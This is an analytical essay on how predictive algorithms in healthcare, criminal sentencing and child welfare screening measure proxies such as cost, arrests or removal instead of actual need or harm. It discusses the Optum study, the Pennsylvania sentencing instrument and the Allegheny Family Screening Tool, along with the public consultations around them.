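In an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2019), an Optum spokesman thanked the researchers for confirming that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". He added that Impact Pro had other features, including one that identifies gaps in a patient's care. An industry analyst in the same article agreed that the algorithm had worked as intended, but said that a hospital would of course get a biased result if it used the algorithm's list of high-cost patients to choose whom to help. On this view, much of the responsibility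 lies with hospitals, which treated a forecast of spending as a measure of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice. Care programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most. Insurance claims record costs well, whereas no single number measures health. Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries, a US professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools.

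They object that total cost is a poor guide even to savings. Care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. In the researchers' experiment, predicting avoidable costs also raised the share of Black patients in the top group.

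### Benjamin's response

Alongside the study, *Science* published *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary by Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton University. Benjamin praised the researchers for identifying how the bias arose but objected to how they described its causes. The researchers had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health care system reduced those patients' use of care. Benjamin replied that Black patients "do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less", and attributed their lack of trust to a medical industry that had not been trustworthy.

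The wording affects what people try to fix. With a new label, the programme would admit more Black patients, but the $1,801 gap in spending between equally ill patients would remain. Benjamin argued that if institutions valued Black people more, the same tool might work similarly for everyone. The commentary also called for tools that assess how institutions produce risk, instead of tools that only score individuals. A hospital that followed this proposal might look for clinics where patients receive less care than they need. That would be a different problem formulation, which none of the three models in the experiment could address.

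### Comparing the ideal and actual targets

In 2021 Obermeyer and colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which explains how other organisations can apply their method. An organisation first lists every algorithm it uses and puts a senior person in charge of the list. It then screens each algorithm for bias and repeats the screening regularly.

In the playbook's example, the screening starts when an auditor asks the head of a hospital team which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts. The team leader is confused and can say only that it predicts risk. The auditor eventually learns from the developer's promotional material that the actual target is next year's medical costs. To find the ideal target, the auditor asks what the scores are used for and learns that they help choose patients for extra care. The ideal target is therefore health needs that extra care could help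 with.

The auditor then sorts patients into score bands and plots the average of the ideal target for each band, with a separate line for each racial or other group. If the lines differ, patients with the same score have different average levels of need depending on their group.

The auditor redraws the chart with different measures of need, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that these measures also have some bias, because they miss people who do not see a doctor. One of their partners, which wanted to help people with diabetes, planned to address this bias by sending home-testing kits to high-risk patients who had never had a blood sugar test.

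The playbook applies the same comparison to other tools. A clinic that predicts missed appointments may want to know who will choose not to come, but its records also include people who could not get there. Emergency departments want to see the most urgent cases first, but the standard triage index depends partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, and resource use varies with race and insurance.

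Patients have a limited part in this work. At one health plan, they sat with doctors, employers and policymakers on a committee that wrote a framework for buying and using algorithms. But when an emergency department needed to define an urgent case, the playbook's team asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Most patients would have struggled to write that list, but they could have helped define "health needs" in the care programme.

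### Whether care programmes still predict cost

Some health programmes choose patients for extra care by their predicted spending, but there seems to be no count of how many. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call it "a common strategy" to predict patients' future medical expenses and offer care management to those with the highest, but they cite the 2019 study for this, so it is not new evidence. Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, a product page online in 2024, advertised software that would identify people for care programmes and forecast both "expenditure costs and medical service needs", but did not specify which forecast determined who got help.

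Bacaj (2026), an executive of a company that sells care management, writes in *Finding the Right Five Percent* that many programmes still rely on blunt tools that emphasise patients' past use of care. Past use has much the same weakness as spending, because it is low for people who need care but do not get it.

eMarketer's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias* summarises a survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Identifying high-risk outpatients was among the most common uses. Only 44% of the hospitals that used predictive models tested them for bias.

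Maryland's public programmes show that an alternative can work on a large scale. *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026) describes scores that cover about 1.4 million people in the state's main Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and about 700,000 in Medicare, which mainly covers older people. The main model predicts avoidable hospital events, the others predict other specific health events, and none predicts total cost. People who cannot get primary care may be more likely to be hospitalised with a preventable complication, so predicting avoidable hospital events may move them up the list, while predicting total cost would move them down.

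It is still a proxy for health need. Since 2024 the Hilltop Institute, which builds the models, has checked whether they predict equally well for different demographic groups, but those checks compare the scores with recorded hospital events, not with need itself. The models also still rely on the assumption that the people at highest risk will benefit most. Goetschius and colleagues cite research in which care coordination reduced avoidable hospital stays among high-risk Medicaid patients but not among Medicare patients.

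Each score comes with the main reasons for the patient's risk, and Hilltop did consult clinical partners about which reasons to show care managers. They chose those that patients and staff could do something about, and left out most facts about the patient's neighbourhood. The consultation did not change what the models predict.

### What patients could have told the hospital

Patients could not have discovered the bias from their own experience of the programme, because someone who did not get a place would not have known how ill other people were or what scores they had. Average scores and costs would not have revealed it either. Black patients in the 2019 study had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile on average, against the 50th) and cost more ($8,442 a year, against $7,540), because they were sicker overall. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared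 people with the same score or the same level of illness.

Patients could have questioned the target if someone had told them what it was. A person who had put off seeing a specialist for lack of a lift or a day off work could have explained, without any statistics, why a small medical bill need not mean good health. The hospital could also have learned this from the research literature, where researchers had reported lower spending on equally needy Black patients for at least two decades. But the question put to patients would have had to mention spending, because patients asked whether the programme should help those with the greatest need would have said yes.

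Patients could not have estimated the size of the gap, or known that a new label would nearly double the Black share of the top group, because that took linked medical and billing records and people who could train competing models. Their views would have been useful on questions the results raised, such as how much weight the new index should give to cost, or whether someone with five well-controlled conditions needs a nurse more than someone with one uncontrolled condition. The 2019 paper describes the manufacturer and the researchers working together on the new target, but does not mention patients taking part.

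## Arrests used to measure crime

Nobody records every offence, so a court cannot check risk scores against actual crime the way a hospital can check its scores against blood tests. Police record the offences that people report or officers discover, and they solve only some of those. Developers therefore train tools for police, judges and parole boards on arrests or convictions, and a "risk of reoffending" is usually the risk of another arrest or conviction.

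Let $O = 1$ if a person commits an offence during the follow-up period, $A = 1$ if police arrest that person, and $G$ the group the person belongs to. Then

$$\Pr(A{=}1 \mid G) = \Pr(O{=}1 \mid G)\Pr(A{=}1 \mid O{=}1, G) + \Pr(O{=}0 \mid G)\Pr(A{=}1 \mid O{=}0, G).$$

Only $\Pr(O{=}1 \mid G)$ and its complement describe offending. An offender's chance of arrest depends on where police patrol, whether victims call them and how many cases the police solve. The last term covers arrests of people who committed no offence.

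Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each, and 200 people in each use illegal drugs. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 80 users there, but only 20 in the second. They also arrest 40 people in the first who do not use drugs. A model trained on arrests will rate the neighbourhoods at 12% and 2%. If courts convict every arrested user and clear everyone else, a model trained on convictions will rate them at 8% and 2%. Using convictions removes the 40 mistaken arrests, but the first neighbourhood's rate is still four times as high because police patrol it more heavily.

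### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated what happens when such records guide the police. They applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol to drug offences that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010. PredPol is a commercial product that forecasts where crime will occur from the type, place and time of past incidents. To estimate where people actually used drugs, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up.

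By this estimate, drug users lived all over Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. The algorithm mostly flagged the same areas. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar across racial groups.

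Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers sent to a flagged area would discover 20% more crime there. When they added these discoveries to the data, the forecasts for the flagged areas rose further above those for the rest of the city. People who lived elsewhere in Oakland and knew drug users there could have pointed out the drug use missing from the records. In cities with police surveillance ordinances, residents might be able to raise such omissions at a public hearing.

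The estimate of drug use depends on honest survey answers and on national patterns holding in Oakland. Drug possession is also close to the worst case for arrest data, since there is usually no victim to call the police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed an algorithm and days when they followed maps drawn by police analysts. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the trial cannot show that either method was unbiased.

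### Where arrests follow crime more closely

Violent crime usually has a victim who can report it and describe the offender. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used such descriptions to test whether police were more likely to arrest Black offenders than White ones for the same kind of violent crime. The data covered incidents that police in 16 US states reported to a national database between 2007 and 2016, including those that never led to an arrest.

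They did not find a uniform bias against Black offenders; the size and direction of the gap depended on the circumstances of the crime. Arrest is therefore a better measure of violent offences than the Oakland results might suggest. It is still uneven, because arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence. Someone who commits a robbery where police solve few robberies will look safer than someone who commits one where they solve many. The database also omits unreported crimes, and a witness can misjudge an offender's race.

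### Pennsylvania's five proposals

A 2010 law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument for judges. The law lets judges use it to help gauge the relative risk that a person will reoffend and endanger the public. The Commission published five proposals between April 2015 and July 2019 and scheduled 19 public hearings on them.

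By law, it had to give associations of prosecutors, police chiefs, public defenders, judges and prison wardens, among others, the chance to testify. People with convictions came under "any other interested person or organization". According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group that campaigned against the instrument, dozens of people from affected communities testified and thousands of Pennsylvanians registered their opposition.

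The Commission built the instrument from the records of 131,055 people the state's courts sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It scores seven features: age, gender, the number and type of earlier convictions, the type of current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. The features stayed the same from April 2018 onwards, but the target changed.

The scales in the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) used arrests, and the Commission was already working to remove those that a minor court had dismissed. The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) counted either a new arrest or a return to state prison for a technical violation, which means breaking the conditions of release without necessarily committing a crime. The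 *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) counted a new arrest only if it led to a conviction, and left out technical violations. The Commission kept that definition in the final version.

| | April 2018 proposal | July 2019 proposal | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome within three years | New arrest, or return to state prison for a technical violation | New arrest that leads to a conviction | New arrest that leads to a conviction |
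| Separate scale for crimes against a person | Yes | No | No |
| People rated high risk | About 16% | About 4% | About 4% |
| What the judge sees | Risk category and a summary of the evidence | "RNR Report Recommended" | "Additional Information Recommended" |

Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1*, part of the adopted rule, states that the Commission used convictions instead of arrests to reduce the instrument's racial impact. The Commission's list of changes since November 2018 does not include this switch, so it probably came in the November 2018 draft, after that June's hearings.

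### What witnesses objected to

Witnesses repeatedly told the Commission that unequal treatment by police and courts had biased its data. Nyssa Taylor of the ACLU of Pennsylvania told PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet, that the tool "would bake in bias" and "conflate risk with character". Many witnesses saw a person's county as a proxy for race, and the adopted instrument excludes both. Others feared that judges would punish people more harshly for a high score, or objected that judges would learn a person's risk but not what treatment might reduce it. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) also found concerns about due process and gender discrimination in the testimony.

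Lawyers as well as campaigners opposed the instrument. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's House of Delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejecting it. WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) reported that the chief public defender of Montgomery County testified against the instrument at the August 2019 hearings.

One dispute was over whether the high-risk label was any better than a coin toss. In response to a review it had requested from master's students at Carnegie Mellon University, the Commission published figures that divide 45,852 people into two nearly equal groups. By the instrument's definition, 52% of the higher-risk group reoffended, compared with 15% of the lower-risk group. The ACLU of Pennsylvania pointed out that a high-risk label was right only about half the time. The Commission called the coin-toss comparison a myth,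 because the instrument had placed 77% of those who reoffended in the higher-risk group.

Both sides had a point. Of the people labeled high-risk, 52% reoffended, while labels assigned at random would have been right about 34% of the time, because about 34% of the whole sample reoffended. But a judge looking at someone with the label cares most about how many people with that label reoffend, and nearly half did not.

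The students recommended using the scores only to identify low-risk people. The Commission refused, but it followed their advice to raise the high-risk threshold from 10 points to 12 on an 18-point scale. It rejected their advice to drop gender, which adds one point to men's scores. Dropping gender would have raised the share of women rated high risk from 7.9% to 14.0%.

### From a risk label to a note on a form

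The Commission made its biggest concession after the Bar Association argued that judges did not need to see the risk score if the aim was to get them more information about a defendant. The Commission agreed and replaced the risk summary with a note on the sentencing form. The note's final wording, in Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.5*, is "Additional Information Recommended", and it is used for both low-risk and high-risk people.

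This protects people from the label, but a judge can still misread the note. About 18% of people fall in the low-risk group and 4% in the high-risk group, so roughly four out of five notes concern people with low scores, and a judge who took the note as a warning would usually be wrong. The change also removed the summary where defendants could have seen the points behind their scores and the instrument's error rates.

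The Commission approved the instrument in September 2019. The ACLU of Pennsylvania still opposed it, but called it far better than earlier versions and told its members that the Commission had heard them. The ACLU credited public pressure with getting the labels hidden and stopping a plan for county probation officers to do a second risk assessment. It also said the Commission had removed many problematic factors, but all seven features in the April 2018 proposal remain in the adopted rule.

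Courts have had to use the instrument since July 1, 2020. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still presented it as in effect in September 2026, and the Commission has since published a revalidation (*Reports and Publications*). But Dasha Pruss, who interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss attributed this partly to counties' habits in ordering pre-sentence reports, the way the form presented information, and the changes that the Commission had made in response to opposition. Many witnesses at the hearings had wanted to stop the instrument, but the hearings only weakened it, and the state still has to maintain it.

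### Repairing the target

One answer to the witnesses is to keep predicting but choose a better outcome to predict, as Pennsylvania did when it switched to convictions. The switch excluded arrests that courts threw out and returns to prison for breaking release conditions. It still missed offences that never led to an arrest, and it made the outcome depend on prosecutors and plea bargains as well.

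Predicting only violent crime would come closer to the law's "threat to public safety", and Fogliato and colleagues' findings suggest that the records would be less biased. The Commission tried this with its scale for crimes against a person. In April 2018 it reported that 11% of people were arrested again for such a crime. By July 2019 it put the rate at just under 5%, and the stricter definition of reoffending probably explains much of the fall. Predictions of an event this rare produce many false alarms. If 50 of every 1,000 people would commit a violent crime, a tool that flagged 70% of them and 20% of the other 950 would flag 35 people correctly and 190 wrongly.

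The Commission dropped the scale for this reason, on the students' advice. The remaining target includes any misdemeanour that leads to a conviction, so someone likely to be caught shoplifting can count as high risk. The more relevant outcome was too rare to predict well.

The Commission also checked the instrument for racial bias. It found that the instrument was similarly accurate across races and, where there was a difference, underestimated the risk of Black offenders. But the Commission compared the scores with reconvictions, so it could not tell whether police are more likely to catch Black offenders for the same conduct. The sentence a judge chose can also affect whether the person offends again, which is called decision dependency.

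A newer test asks whether a score tracks an outcome that it should not. It comes from Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The analyst names at least one acceptable outcome, called a permissible proxy, and an impermissible one, such as race. Using a separate set of records, the analyst converts the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome. The next step is to measure the prediction error, or loss $L$, for each person and each outcome. With one permissible proxy, the test starts from the hypothesis

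$$H_0: \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{impermissible}}] \leq \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{permissible}}],$$

which means that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. If the data are strong enough to reject $H_0$, the score passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the sample may simply be too small. With several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the larger ones.

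Coston tried the test on models that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The standard model passed for gender but not for race. Its predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22). A version trained to hide race also failed, although its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

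The result for race may be misleading because 93% of the records belonged to white students. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average squared error of about $0.93 \times 0.07 = 0.065$, compared with 0.25 for giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades. A score that contained no information about race could therefore appear to predict race better than it predicts grades, and calibration does not remove this difference.

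The test also assumes that the permissible proxies reflect the true outcome better than the impermissible one does. This limits its use in criminal justice, where a score could pass the test for race with reconviction as the permissible proxy and still measure where police patrol. Coston includes a criminal justice example to illustrate the method's limitations, and recommends using it alongside other checks. When a score keeps failing, Coston advises developers to return to problem formulation and consider whether the task suits prediction.

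### Whether to predict at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict people's futures with machine learning and base decisions about them on the results. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems as case studies, including tools that predict reoffending.

Wang and colleagues object to the gap between the target and what people care about, but a better target would not resolve their other objections. An accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision, because it does not show which intervention would help. Training data often come from circumstances different from those in which the system is used. In Pennsylvania, for example, judges began in 2020 to use an instrument based on people sentenced in 2004–2006. Social outcomes are also hard to predict,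 and people often cannot contest a score. Wang and colleagues found that their objections applied to all eight systems they examined and that redesign did not easily avoid them. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone deploys it, rather than critics having to show that it is.

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that even if a tool for deciding whom to jail before trial made equal errors for Black and White defendants, the state would still be locking people up for what they might do. People have long debated whether that is legitimate, and a better label cannot settle the debate. Pennsylvania's witnesses made a related argument when they objected to judging an individual by the record of a group.

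The Commission replied that judges already predict risk. It cited research in which judges tended to overestimate risk, and in which professional judgement combined with statistical data was more accurate than either alone. On this view, putting the burden of proof on developers favours unaided judges, whose errors nobody measures. The argument is weaker in Pennsylvania because, under the final design, judges see no score that they could use to correct their own estimates.

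The hearings also could not decide whether the state should have an instrument, because the 2010 law had already required one. Only the legislature could remove that requirement, so the Commission could not grant what witnesses who opposed any prediction were asking for. Seven Democratic senators introduced a repeal bill in March 2019, but it died after referral to the judiciary committee, as LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019) records.

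In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) predicted the conduct of judges instead of defendants. Pretrial tools often predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court. Their model predicted a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process. They built it as a provocation, not for courts to use, to show that researchers usually study people with little power because institutions collect data about them. But there are also records of judges' decisions. Pennsylvania's courts already send the state's sentencing commission a form for each sentence, with the judge's reasons for any departure from the guidelines.

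## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff at the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have used a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. Like the state's sentencing instrument, the tool predicts an official decision, a judge's order to take the child from home, instead of the harm that people care about. The county has published its methods, an ethics review and several evaluations, so outsiders can trace who had a say in what the tool predicts.

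### From a hotline call to a score

Calls typically come from neighbours or from professionals, such as teachers, who must report their suspicions. The county must start investigating alleged abuse or severe neglect within 24 hours, the developers explain in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of reports on the tool. In other cases, which made up 83% of reports in 2015, the county can "screen in" the call and investigate, or "screen it out" and close it. These cases can involve a parent's drug use or a family's homelessness. The county screened in 48% of them between April 2010 and May 2016.

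The tool supports this discretionary decision by searching county records on the people named in the call and giving each child a score from 1 to 20. A research summary by Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the current rules, which use the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and a child in the household is under 16, the screener sees a high-risk label and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it defaults to closing the call. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, and investigators never see the score.

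### Choosing the outcome

To measure directly the danger a child would face if the county did nothing, the developers would have needed records of families that the agency had left alone for two years after a first call, regardless of what the caller had said. No child welfare agency has such records, so the developers considered four substitutes.

| Outcome | Period of use | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
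| Death or critical injury from maltreatment | Never | Only 21 usable cases in almost five years |
| Confirmed maltreatment | Never | No meaningful definition for the discretionary calls |
| New referral within two years of a screened-out call | August 2016 to November 2018 | Suggests that closing the first call was a mistake |
| Removal from home within two years | Since August 2016 | Suggests serious concern about the child's safety |

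The first version of the tool had two models. With $X$ for the recorded features and $T = 1$ for an investigation, they estimated

$$\Pr(\text{removal} \mid X, T = 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\text{new referral} \mid X, T = 0).$$

The developers split the records this way to address decision dependency. But the chance that a judge removes a child after an investigation differs from the chance that the child comes to harm if nobody investigates. For example, if a few visits and a treatment programme would make a child in great danger safe, that child has a low chance of removal but much to gain from an investigation.

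The re-referral model covered families the county chose not to investigate, but a new referral shows only that someone called about the family again. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives three reasons for dropping the model. Hospital data showed that its scores were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect. Referral is also the most racially uneven step in the process, so the model would have overrepresented Black children. Finally, screeners did not think the calls it scored highly were the ones to investigate.

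The county argues that removal is reasonably independent of its staff, because a judge makes the decision and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. But the agency's investigations help determine which families reach a judge. Of the children referred between 2010 and 2014, 13% of those screened in went into foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those screened out. The difference may be because screeners picked out the children in most danger, or because investigations themselves led to removals. Removal also misses maltreated children whom nobody reports.

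The developers checked the scores against hospital records, which come from outside the child welfare system. Children with the highest removal score were about 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to have a hospital record of self-inflicted injury or suicide (0.65% against 0.03%). The score therefore tracks some real danger. However, this comparison does not show whether poor and richer children with the same score face the same danger, which is the test for label choice bias.

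Some staff noticed that the tool did not predict what screeners meant by "risk". One told the county's evaluators that screeners meant imminent serious harm, while the tool predicted later allegations or foster care. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) cites research that found the same mismatch between the tool's target and what screeners were trying to decide.

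The tool is still in use. In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A parent reading that description would not learn that the model predicts removal.

### Which families the county has records of

The first version drew on records of child welfare cases, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Suppose two mothers each spend a month in drug treatment, one at public expense and the other through private insurance. The county has a record of only the first mother's treatment. If a record of treatment raises the score, their children will get different scores for the same history.

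The county reports that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them. A family with no records of public services may get no score at all, as happened with about 10% of referrals in April 2017. While the first version was in use, the county investigated 23% of referrals without a score, compared with 41% overall. The lower rate may be reasonable, since these families had no known history, but some may have had no history because they had paid for help privately.

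Virginia Eubanks spent time with the county's screeners for her *Wired* article *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018). In a reposted copy of the article, Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, concedes that "We definitely oversample the poor" but says the data can still help protect children. Allegheny County DHS replied that the article had "numerous inaccuracies".

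In late 2018 the second version dropped welfare benefits and most mental health and drug treatment records. This partly addressed the objection about poverty, but the county gave technical reasons for the change: the benefits data no longer matched the older records used for training, and the treatment records varied too much over time. The county kept the jail, probation and child welfare records. Removing features does not change the target, and families who depend on public services may have more contact with professionals who could report them.

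### The consultation in order

In 2014 the county requested proposals for "decision support tools and predictive analytics". It had therefore chosen prediction before it selected a team, although the team still had to work out what to predict and when. The county received 15 proposals and chose a group led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California.

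In mid-2015 the project decided to score children when a call came in, not every child at birth. This was a major choice in framing the problem because it limited the scores to families someone had reported.

The county held six meetings about the project. It collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders" at three early meetings. It then held three open meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. Hornby Zeller Associates, the consultants who evaluated the process, list advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups" as the audience. The consumer groups may have included parents who used the county's services, but the evaluation does not mention any parents the county had investigated.

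The evaluators describe these meetings under the heading "Informing External Stakeholders". People asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters answered that it would use only data the county already had. Participants and presenters also discussed whether the tool could maintain or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities. These discussions most clearly affected the use of race as a feature. The county decided to include race only if it made the model substantially more accurate, and left it out because it did not. The published accounts do not report anyone asking the participants which outcome to predict.

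Two academics, Tim Dare from Auckland and Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley, reviewed the ethics of the design in spring 2016. Their report, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), approves the tool subject to conditions such as staff training, monitoring and adequate funding. They argue that screeners make these decisions with or without a tool, so the county should compare the tool's errors with the screeners' errors. They also see "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". They do not examine whether removal is the right thing to predict.

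Dare and Gambrill considered whether biased records could reinforce themselves, as they can in predictive policing. They thought the danger was smaller in child welfare screening because a high score leads to a home visit meant to find out the family's real situation and help. That argument depends on families experiencing investigations as help. It is also weaker because the model predicts removal, and a removal that results from an investigation can become training data for a later version.

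The reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, were among the researchers who submitted the winning proposal, according to the developers' own report. The county calls their review independent, which the advocacy group NCCPR called a "stretch". In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County DHS agreed with the reviewers' conclusions and decided that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see all the data.

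The meetings did win support. Scott Hollander, who runs KidsVoice, which advocates for children in the system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several and that "people took them seriously". After the tool's launch, the evaluators interviewed outsiders from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, who also felt positive about it. For a later project, Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) does list families, with a focus on fathers, among the groups the county had met for feedback.

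### The county's defence

The county argued for the tool on the grounds that, before 2016, screeners could look up hundreds of facts about a family but had no consistent way to weigh them. According to the developers, screeners screened out one in four of the children whom the model rated highest risk, and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to a removal within two years. The developers were judging the screeners by the tool's own target, but their figures do suggest that the county was investigating many families for little benefit.

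A Stanford University team compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred afterwards. After the launch, investigators more often found that a family needed further help, and the county did not investigate a larger share of children. The racial gap in case openings shrank. But the team found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, which was one of the county's aims. Children who were screened out were also no less likely to be referred again. The county published both the good and the disappointing results.

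Screeners also seem to have used the tool with some care. In its first year, a fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones they were shown.

The county also changed the model in response to its staff. Screeners asked for the score to include the current allegation, which the original design had deliberately left out, and the county agreed. It changed the target variable partly because screeners doubted the re-referral scores. One screener had told the evaluators that staff should have been able to contribute to the design before the launch. The influence staff later had makes the lack of a similar channel for parents more striking.

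### What parents and other critics said

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) studied what affected communities thought of such algorithms. Families in that research objected to treating poverty as a sign of bad parenting, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026). Two of the study's five authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had led the tool's development, so they helped to document the objection, but three years after the tool's launch.

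For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profit organisations. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary, participants saw predictive models as widening surveillance by agencies that punished families instead of supporting them. They feared that the models would perpetuate racism and wanted no demographic factors or postcodes in them. They also thought the money would do more good if it went to families, and that affected families should have more say in how agencies use such technology.

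The county wrote that these concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that nobody had shown participants the evidence of shrinking racial gaps, and that some of the comments were about child welfare in general. That is a fair reply to the prediction that the tool would worsen racism. But measuring racial gaps cannot show whether parents should have less say, or whether the county should have spent about $1.2 million on the first version and its evaluations instead of on rent or childcare.

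### Two comparisons of racial disparity

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the county's conclusion. According to Pandey and Saxena's account of the paper, following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigations. Workers reduced this to 9% by considering each family's situation as a whole and allowing for the algorithm's limits.

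The county relies on *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), which compared decisions before and after the launch and used referrals that the tool did not affect to account for other changes. Among the highest-risk referrals, the racial gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) describes this study as independent, although two of the study's three authors developed the tool. But the Stanford evaluators also found a smaller gap, and so did a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado.

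Both findings can be true because Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool acting alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers with and without the tool. Suppose the gap was 12 points when workers decided alone, 20 when the tool decided alone and 9 when workers used the tool. The tool would then have reduced the gap, but only because workers often disagreed with it. A policy that pressed workers to follow the score more closely could then widen the gap.

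The ACLU and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group also audited the tool. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, they found that it led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents. The county's own figures for the first version also show a racial gap, with 47% of Black children and 39% of white children scoring 15 or more. The county's 2024 research summary does not cite the audit, and it lists the work by Cheng and colleagues as a reference without discussing it. The county generally responds to such findings by saying that the records already reflected racial disparities and that the tool should be judged against what screeners did before.

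None of these comparisons shows how many children in each group were in danger. A smaller gap in investigations is an improvement if prejudice caused the earlier gap, but equal rates would not prove that the county was investigating the right families.

### Did official records filter out the objections?

Pandey and Saxena argue that public participation often leaves a system unchanged because the agency decides in advance how to record it, for example by counting meetings or sorting feedback into themes. The agency then records comments that fit these categories but not objections to the whole project. They call this the "legibility trap" and think better-run meetings cannot fix it unless the categories change.

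The two researchers tested the idea on 22 documents, eight about the Allegheny tool and the rest about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. For each document, they noted whose voices it included, what words described the public's input, how officials justified decisions, where community views appeared in the text and what was missing. Both coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they agreed. They chose the three cases for their useful differences, so the study can illustrate a mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

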